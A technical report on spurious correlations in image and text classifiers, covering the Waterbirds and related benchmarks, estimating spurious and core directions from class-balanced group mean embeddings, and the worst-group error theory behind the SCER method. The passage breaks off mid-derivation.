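# Finding spurious and core directions from group mean embeddings, and training classifiers not to rely on the spurious ones

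## The problem, the data and the parts of the classifier

A spurious correlation is an association between a label and another feature of the data that holds in the training set but may fail where people later use the model. The usual small example is Waterbirds, where a classifier must tell pictures of waterbirds from pictures of landbirds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it from two existing photograph collections. They cut birds out of one collection and labelled seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, albatrosses, mallards) as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then pasted each bird onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from the other collection. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background.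 Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show a landbird on land and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

A program that ignored the bird and went by the background alone would label 95.0% of these images correctly and get every one of the 56 wrong (own calculation). The 56 make up 1.2% of the set, so getting them all wrong lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 points. Trained networks fail in the same way, but less severely. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. The failure appeared only on new images, since training accuracy was at least 99.9% even on the worst combination.

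### Classes, domains and groups

The *class*, written $y$, is the label that the classifier should predict: landbird or waterbird. The *domain*, written $d$, is the value of the attribute that someone suspects of being a spurious cue, here the background. (Many papers call it the attribute and write $a$.) A *group* consists of all examples that share one class and one domain. In the majority groups the cue agrees with the usual pattern, and in the minority groups it does not. Waterbirds has four groups:

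| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 (majority) | about 184 (minority) |
| **Waterbird** | 56 (minority) | about 1,057 (majority) |

The two approximate counts are own calculations from the total and the 95% rule.

The classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns an input into a vector of $p$ numbers, the *embedding* $z$. The *head* is the last, linear layer, and its weight vectors turn the embedding into class scores. With two classes, one weight vector $\beta$ and a constant $\beta_0$ are enough. The classifier predicts "waterbird" when $\beta^\top z + \beta_0$ is positive and "landbird" otherwise. Because the head is linear, moving any embedding by a vector $v$ changes its score by $\beta^\top v$. So if changing the background tends to move embeddings in one direction, a single inner product gives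 the effect of that change on the score.

To find such a direction, one first computes the *group mean* $\mu(y,d)$, the average embedding in each cell of the table. The difference between two means in the same row isolates the background cue, because the class of bird is fixed, and the difference between two means in the same column isolates the class. The diagonal comparison, landbirds on land against waterbirds on water, changes both at once. Comparing plain class averages is close to this diagonal comparison, because about 95% of the waterbirds but only 5% of the landbirds have water behind them. If a change of background shifts the embeddings of both classes equally, the difference between the class averages contains the full class difference plus about 0.9 of the background difference (own calculation).

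*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, SCER, on these comparisons. SCER averages the row differences to get a spurious direction and the column differences to get a core direction. How well a row difference isolates the cue depends on the data. In Waterbirds the experimenters chose the backgrounds themselves, but in a collection of found photographs, two cells of the same row may also differ in lighting, age, clothing or anything else that correlates with the cue, and the difference of means includes all of these differences.

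### Training on the average and on the worst group

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training. It chooses the parameters that give the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as the classifier's scores favour the wrong class. Averaging over examples weights each group by its size. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land make up 73.0% of the training examples and waterbirds on land 1.2% (own calculation), so using a cue that helps the first group and hurts the second lowers the average loss.

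*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. Measuring it takes enough examples of the rare groups, so Sagawa and colleagues divided each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, and reweighted the groups to their training proportions when they reported average accuracy. Few real projects have enough rare examples to do this. A validation set of the same size (1,199 images) with the training proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and one more mistake would lower that group's accuracy by 7 points (own calculation). *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of the examples assigned to it that belong to it, and worst-case precision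 is the lowest such share among the classes.

*GroupDRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the largest group loss instead of the average loss. Its objective is $\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At every step it picks a group at random, draws an example from it, multiplies that group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step on the example in proportion to $q_g$. Groups with persistently high loss therefore gain weight exponentially. With $\eta = 0.01$, the default setting of Park and colleagues, if one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by about 1%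 with each update of both groups, and by a factor of 2.7 after a hundred updates of each (own calculation). GroupDRO requires a group label for every training example, though not at test time. A large network can push the training loss of every group to nearly zero, which leaves no worst group to favour, and GroupDRO clearly outperformed ERM only with early stopping or a much stronger penalty on large network weights. SCER adds to GroupDRO a penalty on spurious reliance and a reward for core reliance.

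### The other benchmarks

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, a 2026 paper, still uses Waterbirds, along with a harder variant whose training set has no minority images. Most of the evidence on SCER and competing methods comes from five other datasets.

In CelebA, the classifier sorts photographs of celebrities into blond and not blond. The spurious cue is gender, and blond men form the smallest group. In the *MetaShift* (2022) task, the classifier tells cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, where cats tend to appear indoors and dogs outdoors.

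ColorMNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier has to separate low digits (presumably zero to four) from high ones, and the spurious cue is the colour, red or green, that the experimenters give each digit. They also assign wrong labels to a quarter of the images, so a classifier that ignores colour and uses only shape can be right at most about 75% of the time. In training, colour agrees with the label in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the version, and so predicts the label better than shape does. In the test set, colour agrees with the label in only 10% of cases.

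The other two are text datasets. In CivilComments, the classifier decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is a mention of one of eight demographic categories, such as female, black or Muslim. A coarser version merges the eight into a single attribute for whether the comment mentions any of them. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word (nobody, no, never, nothing) in the second sentence, because the crowdworkers who wrote these second sentences often used one to produce a contradiction. Entailments that contain a negation word are the rarest group.

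Park and colleagues give these sizes for the training sets; the ratios are own calculations.

| Dataset | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 3,498 | 56 | 62 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 71,629 | 1,387 | 52 |
| MetaShift | 2,276 | 789 | 196 | 4 |
| ColorMNIST, 80% agreement | 30,000 | 12,228 | 3,002 | 4 |
| ColorMNIST, 90% | 30,000 | 13,756 | 1,469 | 9 |
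| ColorMNIST, 95% | 30,000 | 14,518 | 731 | 20 |
| ColorMNIST, 99% | 30,000 | 15,111 | 138 | 110 |
| ColorMNIST, one group left out | 30,000 | 15,249 | 0 | – |
| CivilComments | 148,304 | 31,282 | 1,003 | 31 |
| CivilComments, coarse version | 269,038 | 148,186 | 12,731 | 12 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 67,376 | 1,521 | 44 |

Researchers do not agree that all of these are cases of spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift as spurious correlation, MultiNLI as attribute imbalance, meaning that some values of the attribute are rare, and CivilComments as a mixture of attribute and class imbalance. The disagreement may come partly from their measure, the normalised mutual information between attribute and class, which stays low for a rare cue even if the cue strongly predicts one class when it occurs.

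### What makes a cue spurious

The two-by-two table does not show which of the bird and the background is the class and which is the cue. If the task were to tell lakes from forests, the rows and columns would swap, and the direction to suppress would become the one to keep. The same feature extractor would produce identical embeddings for both tasks, so no calculation on them can determine which direction is spurious. Somebody has to decide which relations should hold where the classifier will be used.

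Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for a correlation that is not causal because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both sides. Machine-learning researchers seldom use that test. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not generalise to new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it was harmful (80) and that a person would not use it (53), with some papers counted more than once. They conclude that spuriousness is "rarely a property of the data itself".

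A correlation can be open to one of these objections and not another. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is not causal, but it is stable and good enough for prediction. Bell and Wang also discuss a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to use a metal token, which technicians place on the patient in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token might go on predicting the disease at the same hospitals if the technicians kept the same habits. A doctor would still call it irrelevant, and relying on it at a new hospital could do harm. Waterbirds rests on a similar assumption, that the background has no bearing on what the bird is, but real ducks do spend their time on water. If an app's users photograph birds on ponds and in woods, the background is useful evidence, and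 a classifier that discards it will make more mistakes. The background is worthless, though, for sorting pictures taken at a rescue centre.

Deciding which attributes are spurious takes judgement, even with a formal definition. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the class. The attribute predicts the class very well in the training set, so "non-predictive" can only refer to other data. Yang and colleagues require the association to hold in the training set but not in the test set, so whoever assembles the test set decides which associations are spurious. In Waterbirds, the experimenters made that decision when they split each class evenly between the backgrounds in the test set. No classifier can generalise to every possible distribution, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which ones they have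 in mind. Before a team computes any group means, it should name the cue, describe the conditions in which the classifier will have to work, and explain why the classifier should not rely on the cue there.

The next step is to estimate the two directions from the group means and measure how strongly the head relies on each. The third is to check the assumptions that connect these measurements to worst-group error, above all that a change of domain shifts the embeddings equally in every class. It makes sense only after these checks to penalise reliance on the spurious direction or remove that direction from the embeddings, and then to evaluate the new classifier group by group.

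## Estimating the two directions from group means

Estimating the directions requires a feature extractor and examples labeled by both class and domain. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pass every example through the extractor and store its embedding.
2. Average the embeddings in each group to obtain the group means $\mu(y,d)$.
3. Fix an order for the domains and an order for the classes, and subtract in that order every time.
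4. Average the domain differences over the classes to get the spurious direction, and the class differences over the domains to get the core direction.

For Waterbirds, write $+$ for waterbird, $-$ for landbird, $W$ for a water background and $L$ for a land background. With water before land and waterbird before landbird, the directions are

$$\Delta_{\text{spur}} = \tfrac12\big[\mu(+,W)-\mu(+,L)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\mu(-,W)-\mu(-,L)\big],$$

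$$\Delta_{\text{core}} = \tfrac12\big[\mu(+,W)-\mu(-,W)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\mu(+,L)-\mu(-,L)\big].$$

Each class and each domain counts equally, however many examples it has. The order is arbitrary, but it has to stay the same. If someone subtracted land from water for waterbirds and water from land for landbirds, two identical background effects would cancel to zero. A fixed order also makes the sign of the result readable: when $\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is positive, a water background pushes the head towards "waterbird". (Park and colleagues put absolute values around the differences in their main definition of SCER, which discards these signs, although the proof in their appendix keeps them.)

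### A running example in two dimensions

Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, and that the four groups have these invented means:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | (−1, −1.5) | (−1, 1.5) |
| **Waterbird** | (1, −1.5) | (1, 1.5) |

Within each group, the two numbers vary independently with variance 1, so the within-group covariance $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. All figures derived from this example are this report's own calculations.

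For waterbirds, the mean on water minus the mean on land is (1, 1.5) − (1, −1.5) = (0, 3). The difference is the same for landbirds, so the spurious direction is (0, 3). The waterbird mean minus the landbird mean is (2, 0) on either background, so the core direction is (2, 0). Changing the background shifts the mean embedding by three within-group standard deviations, while changing the bird shifts it by two, so the background is easier to predict from the embedding.

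Cues of roughly this relative size do occur. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) measured them in UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two spurious cues, the background and a second object. Embeddings of two pictures with the same class and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. The average fell to 0.584 when only the class differed, and by almost as much when only the background differed. The encoder was frozen, so it had not been trained on the spurious correlation in that dataset.

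### Why the comparison must stay within a class

It is tempting to skip the groups and subtract the average of all pictures on land from the average of all pictures on water. Suppose that the running example has equally many waterbirds and landbirds, and that the background agrees with the bird 95% of the time. Then 95% of the pictures on water show waterbirds, and their average is

$$0.95\,(1,\,1.5) + 0.05\,(-1,\,1.5) = (0.9,\,1.5).$$

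The same calculation gives an average of (−0.9, −1.5) on land. The raw difference between the domains is therefore (1.8, 3), but the correct answer is (0, 3). The angle between the two vectors is $\arctan(1.8/3)$, about 31 degrees.

The raw difference between the classes is worse. Waterbirds average 0.95 (1, 1.5) + 0.05 (1, −1.5) = (1, 1.35) and landbirds average (−1, −1.35), so the difference is (2, 2.7) instead of (2, 0). It is $\arctan(2.7/2)$, or about 53 degrees, from the core direction, which makes it closer to the spurious direction. The two raw differences are less than 6 degrees apart, although the true directions are perpendicular.

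If the classes and the domains are balanced and the cue agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of cases, the raw domain difference equals $\Delta_{\text{spur}} + (2\rho-1)\,\Delta_{\text{core}}$ and the raw class difference equals $\Delta_{\text{core}} + (2\rho-1)\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. The second term in each is zero only at $\rho = 0.5$. At 80% agreement, the domain difference is still off by 22 degrees and the class difference by 42. With the group sizes of Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds, the raw domain difference would contain about $0.84\,\Delta_{\text{core}}$ and be off by 29 degrees.

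This contamination would harm training. A head with $\beta = (1, 0)$ uses only the bird. Its inner product with the true spurious direction is 0, but with the raw domain difference it is 1.8, so a penalty based on the raw difference would push the head away from using the bird. The raw difference is also a misleading measure of progress. *BiasFlow* (2026) defines its spurious direction as the line between the two pooled domain averages, and warns that class composition can dominate this axis once training has brought the within-class means together. In the running example, if training removed the background effect completely, the raw difference would be (1.8, 0), which points along the core direction. Someone monitoring only the raw difference would see a strong "background direction" even though the group means no longer depended on the background. For that reason, *BiasFlow* also measures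 the separation of the domains within each class, and applies its penalty there.

Weighting the groups in each class equally also solves the problem for the core direction. $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ equals the difference between two balanced class means, each the plain average of the class's two group means. In the running example, the balanced means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) uses this kind of balanced mean to remove the effect of unequal subset sizes, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) tries to estimate the same mean by splitting each class into a majority and a minority. Both methods work without domain labels, so they have to estimate which samples belong to each subset.

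### More than two classes or domains

With $k$ domains, the pairwise differences no longer lie on one line. For each domain, average its group means over the $m$ classes with equal weight, and subtract the average over all domains:

$$a_d = \frac1m\sum_y \mu(y,d) \;-\; \frac1{mk}\sum_{y,d'} \mu(y,d').$$

The class-averaged difference between domains $i$ and $j$ is then $a_i - a_j$. There are $k(k-1)/2$ such differences, but they span at most $k-1$ dimensions because the vectors $a_d$ sum to zero. This is at most a line for two domains and a plane for three.

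Averaging all the pairwise differences into one vector works badly. With three domains in a fixed order, the average is

$$\tfrac13\big[(a_1-a_2)+(a_1-a_3)+(a_2-a_3)\big] = \tfrac23\,(a_1-a_3),$$

and the middle domain drops out (own calculation). Which domain is in the middle depends on an arbitrary listing. A single average makes sense if the domains have a natural order, such as dim, normal and bright lighting, or if only one contrast matters. The formula of Park and colleagues averages over classes and leaves open how to combine several pairs of domains.

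Keeping several directions is safer because linearly readable information about the domain disappears only when all the differences between domain means are zero. This follows from a theorem, restated in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), that no linear predictor of an attribute can do better than a constant if the mean embedding is the same for every value of that attribute. *LEACE* (2023), a concept-erasure method, accordingly removes a whole subspace, the column space of the cross-covariance between embeddings and concept labels. With one indicator per domain, the differences between the domain means span this space. If only one direction can be used, *The Geometry of Truth* suggests the top left singular vector of the cross-covariance matrix, which for two values is the mean difference. Both methods use one set of labels at a time, so for a spurious cue they should start from the class-balanced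 vectors $a_d$ to avoid the contamination described above.

For classes, we can choose directions to match the head. A head with one weight vector per class compares classes $i$ and $j$ using the difference $\beta_i - \beta_j$, so the matching core direction is the difference between the mean embeddings of those two classes, averaged over domains. In MultiNLI, this gives one direction for contradiction against entailment and one for each pair that includes the neutral class.

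The directions are harder to estimate when there are several cues, because each additional cue divides the pictures into smaller groups. In UrbanCars, where the cues are the background and a second object, a random pair of pictures from different classes shares neither cue in 81.9% of cases, one in 17.2% and both in 0.9%. These percentages are consistent with each cue agreeing with the class 95% of the time, independently of the other. In that case, both cues would disagree with the class in only one in 400 pictures from each class (own calculation). Estimating the background direction with the class and the second object held fixed would have to rely on those pictures.

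### How far off a group mean can be

A mean of $n$ examples misses the true mean by a random vector. In coordinate $j$ the error has variance $\Sigma_{jj}/n$, and adding up the coordinates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu-\mu\|^2 = \frac{\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

*Estimation of multiple mean vectors in high dimension* (Blanchard, Fermanian and Marienwald, 2024) uses the expected squared error of the sample mean as the baseline for judging other estimators. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 coordinates. If each has unit variance, the mean of the 56 waterbirds on land has an expected squared error of 36.6, which is an error vector of length about 6. For the 3,498 landbirds on land, the length is about 0.8.

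Extending the running example to 2,048 dimensions, with 2,046 added coordinates of unit-variance noise, shows how this affects the directions. With the group sizes of Waterbirds, the estimate of $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ contains a noise vector of length about 3.5, while the true direction has length 3. In this many dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to the signal, so the estimated direction is about 50 degrees away from the true one. The core direction has the same noise and a shorter signal, so its estimate is off by about 61 degrees. Real embeddings do not have unit variance in every coordinate, but the average squared distance between examples and their group mean gives an estimate of the trace. Another check is to split each group randomly into halves, estimate the direction from each half, and compare the results. In the extended example, the two estimates of the spurious direction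 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.26.

The noise matters much less for measuring an existing head. If the weight vector $\beta$ is scaled so that the score has a standard deviation of 1 within groups, the inner product $\beta^\top\hat\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ has a standard error of only about 0.08, because only the noise along $\beta$, one direction out of 2,048, affects it. An estimated direction that is 50 degrees off can therefore still give a good measurement. It is much less suitable for anything that uses the whole vector, such as a penalty whose gradient pushes the head along the estimated direction, or a projection that removes that direction.

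The 0.08 figure holds only if $\beta$ does not depend on the sample. The networks of Sagawa and colleagues classified almost all training images correctly, even in the group where they failed on new images, so that group's training embeddings must lie closer to the correct side than its new embeddings do. Estimating the means from held-out data avoids this problem. The Waterbirds validation set is a quarter the size of the training set, but it should contain more than twice as many waterbirds on land than the training set does, because its backgrounds are evenly split (own calculation).

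### Means from batches

While the extractor is still learning, the embeddings change at every step, and so do the group means. Park and colleagues recompute the covariance at each step. They report 0.0988 seconds per step for SCER and 0.0915 for GroupDRO. The difference is too small for a fresh pass over thousands of images, so the group means presumably come from the current batch as well. Their default batch sizes are 108 for images and 32 for text. If the batches are random, the smallest group appears in them this often (own calculations):

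| Dataset | Batch size | Expected examples of the smallest group | Batches with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 108 | 1.3 | 28% |
| CelebA | 108 | 0.9 | 40% |
| MetaShift | 108 | 9.3 | under 0.1% |
| ColorMNIST, 99% agreement | 108 | 0.5 | 61% |
| MultiNLI | 32 | 0.2 | 79% |

If a batch has no examples from a group, that group's mean is undefined. If it has only one, the error in the estimated mean has length about 45, assuming 2,048 dimensions with unit variance in each. Choosing batches differently can't help when a group is missing from the whole training set.

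Means over the full data set are the best choice if the extractor is frozen, since one pass is enough. If the extractor is being trained, each update of the means requires another pass, and the means become outdated between updates. Gradients also don't flow through stored means, so a penalty that uses them can change the head but cannot train the extractor to move the groups closer together.

A running average takes less computation. Whenever a group appears in a batch, its stored mean $\hat\mu$ is replaced by $(1-\alpha)\,\hat\mu + \alpha\,\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the group's average in that batch. If the extractor stays fixed, the variance of the running average is that of a single batch mean divided by $(2-\alpha)/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is a factor of 19, and for the rarest group of Waterbirds the typical length of the error falls from about 38 to about 9 (own calculation).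 But the average lags behind the extractor by about ten updates, which for a rare group can be many more training steps.

Balancing batches by group addresses the shortage directly. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) draws each example with a weight of one over the size of its group, so that every group contributes equally in expectation. It guesses the groups from whether blurring an image changes the prediction. With four groups, a batch of 108 would hold about 27 examples of each, and the error for the rarest would have a length of about 10 (own calculation). However, those 27 are drawn from the same 56 photographs, so redrawing them cannot bring the error below 6, the limit set by having only those photographs. Balancing also removes the correlation between cue and class from the batches, which itself discourages the classifier from relying on the cue. If a method with balanced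 batches beats one without them, the improvement may therefore come from the balancing rather than the directions.

### What shrinkage can and cannot do

Statisticians have a classical answer to noisy means in high dimension, which is to pull the estimate towards a fixed point. The lecture notes *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) give the basic result: in three or more dimensions, the James–Stein estimator has a smaller expected squared error than the sample mean, whatever the true mean is. For an observed vector $X$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $p$ coordinates, *Kernel Mean Estimation and Stein's Effect* (2013) writes it as

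$$\hat\delta(X) = \left(1-\frac{(p-2)\,\sigma^2}{\|X\|^2}\right)X.$$

This formula cuts the expected squared error of the noisy spurious direction in the extended example from 12.6 to about 5.2. But it only rescales $X$, so the estimate becomes shorter and still points 50 degrees away from the true direction. A projection that removes the estimated direction would therefore not change.

To turn the vector, one has to shrink towards something other than zero. Srinath and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators*, explain the limits of this: shrinking towards any chosen subspace beats the raw estimate, but the gain is large only if the truth lies close to that subspace. Blanchard and colleagues choose the targets from the data. They estimate each mean as a weighted average of the sample means of several groups, with weights $\omega_k$, and the expected squared error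 for group 1 is

$$\Big\|\sum_k \omega_k(\mu_k-\mu_1)\Big\|^2 + \sum_k \omega_k^2\,\frac{\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma_k)}{n_k}.$$

The first term is the bias from borrowing, and the second is the remaining noise. Groups with nearby means and many examples should get large weights. The method does not require knowing beforehand which groups are similar, and its guarantees improve as the variance spreads over more dimensions.

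Good estimates of two group means can give a poor estimate of the difference between them. In the extended example, waterbirds on water are a useful neighbour for estimating the mean of waterbirds on land, because the two means are only 3 apart and the large group has little noise. The formula of Blanchard and colleagues would give the neighbour about 77% of the weight and cut the error bound for the rare mean by about three quarters. But the estimated difference between the two waterbird means, which is supposed to measure the background effect, would keep its direction and shrink to 23% of its length.

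A better target uses the other class. If a change of background shifts both classes equally, the mean of waterbirds on land should equal $\mu(+,W) + \mu(-,L) - \mu(-,W)$. In the extended example, this prediction has an error of length 3.7, compared with 6 for the average of the 56 photographs and 3.2 for the best mixture of the two. The estimate of the spurious direction improves modestly, with its noise falling from 3.5 to 3.0 and its angular error from 50 to 45 degrees. The mixture is equivalent to giving the landbird comparison about three quarters of the weight, since landbirds have more examples in their smaller group. It also assumes additivity, so a test of additivity needs the unmixed means.

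### Mean differences and probe weights

Many researchers instead train a linear classifier, usually called a probe, to tell embeddings with a concept from embeddings without it, and use its weight vector as the direction. In interpretability research, such a direction is called a *concept activation vector*. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares probe weights with what it calls pattern-based vectors. A probe predicts the label from the embedding, while the pattern-based method uses linear regression to predict each coordinate of the embedding from the label. For a 0/1 label, the slope for each coordinate is its covariance with the label divided by the label's variance, which equals the difference between the two group means in that coordinate.

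A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the difference in group means because they also account for noise. If the groups are Gaussian with a shared covariance $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. In the running example, $\Sigma$ is the identity, so the two directions are the same. If the two numbers instead have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, the spurious direction is still (0, 3), but the best probe for the background within a class has weights proportional to (−0.8, 1), about 39 degrees away. Subtracting part of the bird coordinate cancels some of the noise that the two coordinates share. The probe therefore detects the background better, since the backgrounds are 5 standard deviations apart along its weight vector and only 3 along the mean difference.

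The probe is a misleading measure of reliance. The head $\beta = (1,0)$ gives the same average score on land and on water, and its inner product with the mean difference is correctly 0. Its cosine with the probe weights is −0.62, which would suggest that water shifts its predictions towards "landbird". Pahde and colleagues constructed a similar case, with a classifier designed to be insensitive to a concept. The mean difference always gave zero sensitivity, but the sensitivity computed from the weights of a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, depended on the angle of the irrelevant noise. They also prove that probe weights scale the wrong way when units change. Multiplying one coordinate by $\gamma$ multiplies that entry of the mean difference by $\gamma$, but divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression by $\gamma$.

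The experiments with real networks used cues that could be added to an image, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. The true direction was the change in an image's embedding when the cue was added. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, and on all three controlled datasets, the mean difference was closer to this direction than the probe weights were, but the probe weights separated the examples better. Comparing against this direction favours the mean difference, because both are differences between embeddings, but it is the right comparison for measuring how a cue moves an embedding.

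Pahde and colleagues also fine-tuned networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the estimated direction. In a ResNet-18 with the timestamp cue, using the mean difference raised accuracy on images that all carried the timestamp from 54% to 73%, while using any of four types of probe raised it to at most 60%. But the mean difference lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, whereas the probes kept it at 82% or more. For the brightness cue in the same network, three of the four probes did better than the mean difference and the fourth matched it.

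Small groups are also a problem for linear probes, because many different probes can fit them equally well. Waterbirds has 1,113 training images of waterbirds, and a ResNet-50 represents each one with 2,048 coordinates, so a linear probe can generally fit any assignment of background labels to them perfectly. The regularisation then determines which of the many perfect solutions training produces. Pahde and colleagues found that probe weights varied with regularisation strength and random seed, whereas a mean difference has nothing to tune. They still recommend probes for deciding whether a concept is present in a particular image, where separating the examples matters more than the direction in which the concept moves them.

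## How reliance on each direction sets the worst-group error

With estimates of the two directions in hand, the next step is to measure how strongly a head relies on each. *Spurious reliance*, written $s$, and *core reliance*, written $c$, are

$$s=\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta}},\qquad c=\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta}}.$$

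The denominator is the standard deviation of the head's score within a group. In Waterbirds, $s=1$ means that a change from land to water raises the average score by one such standard deviation, and $c$ measures the effect of a change from landbird to waterbird in the same units. Park and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, these two numbers determine the error on every group. Their Theorem 1 amounts to

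$$E_{\text{worst}}=\Phi\big(\tfrac12|s|-\tfrac12c\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

### Deriving the four group errors

The proof first assumes that the embeddings in each group follow a Gaussian distribution. A linear head turns a Gaussian embedding into a Gaussian score with mean $\beta^\top\mu(y,d)+\beta_0$. Let $y=+1$ stand for waterbird and $y=-1$ for landbird. The head makes a mistake when the score and $y$ have opposite signs, which happens with probability

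$$E(y,d)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{y\,\big(\beta^\top\mu(y,d)+\beta_0\big)}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta}}\right).$$

The denominator is the same for all four groups because of a second assumption, that they share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

Additivity comes in next. Let $d=+1$ stand for water and $d=-1$ for land, and let $m$ be the plain average of the four group means. If a change of background shifts both classes equally, then

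$$\mu(y,d)=m+\tfrac{y}{2}\,\Delta_{\text{core}}+\tfrac{d}{2}\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}.$$

Park and colleagues list two conditions: the core difference is the same in both domains, and the spurious difference is the same in both classes. Either condition implies the other. The four group means are then the corners of a parallelogram, as Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*.

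The remaining constant, $\beta_0$, sets the decision threshold. Park and colleagues assume that the classes are balanced and that the training data come almost entirely from the two majority groups, and they set $\beta_0=-\beta^\top\mathbb{E}[z]$. The average training embedding is then halfway between the mean embeddings of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The core and spurious terms in the formula for $\mu(y,d)$ cancel when these two means are averaged, so the midpoint is $m$.

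Substituting $\beta_0=-\beta^\top m$ into the error formula gives

$$E_{\text{majority}}=\Phi\big(-\tfrac12c-\tfrac12s\big),\qquad E_{\text{minority}}=\Phi\big(-\tfrac12c+\tfrac12s\big).$$

The two majority groups have the same error, and so do the two minority groups. The worst-group error is the larger of these two values, $\Phi(\tfrac12|s|-\tfrac12c)$. If $s$ exceeds $c$, the head misclassifies more than half of the examples in each minority group.

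Park and colleagues write the first term as $\pm\tfrac12s$, with the plus sign when $s$ is positive and the minority groups have the highest error, and the minus sign when $s$ is negative and the majority groups do. The term therefore equals $+\tfrac12|s|$ in both cases. This matters for the penalty they build from the theorem, because pushing $s$ below zero raises the worst-group error again.

They also write each term as the product of an "alignment" and a "magnitude", for example $\operatorname{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\|_\Sigma$. The alignment has the magnitude in its denominator, so the magnitude cancels and the product is $s$. Moving the group means further apart in a direction orthogonal to $\beta$ therefore does not change the error.

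The error formula holds for any linear head with its threshold at $m$, however $\beta$ was trained and whatever the size of the minority groups. The derivation used the scarcity of minority examples only to help place the threshold, and the average embedding equals $m$ whenever each class and each background makes up half of the data (own calculation).

### What ordinary training learns

Scarcity matters more for the second result of Park and colleagues, which gives the weights that ERM finds. Suppose that the training data contain only waterbirds on water, with mean $\mu_1$, and landbirds on land, with mean $\mu_0$. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the quadratic terms in the log-likelihood ratio cancel:

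$$\log\frac{p(z\mid +)}{p(z\mid -)}=(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12(\mu_1+\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

With balanced classes, this ratio is also the log-odds that the picture shows a waterbird. A linear head with the usual cross-entropy loss models the log-odds as a linear function of the embedding. Here that form is exactly right, so with unlimited data training recovers the formula. The two groups differ in both bird and background, so

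$$\beta_{\text{ERM}}\;\propto\;\Sigma^{-1}\big(\Delta_{\text{core}}+\Delta_{\text{spur}}\big).$$

The last term of the log-likelihood ratio puts the threshold at $m$, as the theorem requires.

In the running example, $\Sigma$ is the identity, the core direction is (2, 0) and the spurious direction is (0, 3), so ERM learns the weights (2, 3). The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{13}$ within each group, which gives $s=9/\sqrt{13}\approx2.50$ and $c=4/\sqrt{13}\approx1.11$. The error is 3.6% on the majority groups and 75.6% on the minority groups.

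The minority error is above 50% here because the backgrounds are easier to tell apart than the birds. For ERM weights, $c-s$ has the same sign as

$$\Delta_{\text{core}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{core}}-\Delta_{\text{spur}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{spur}},$$

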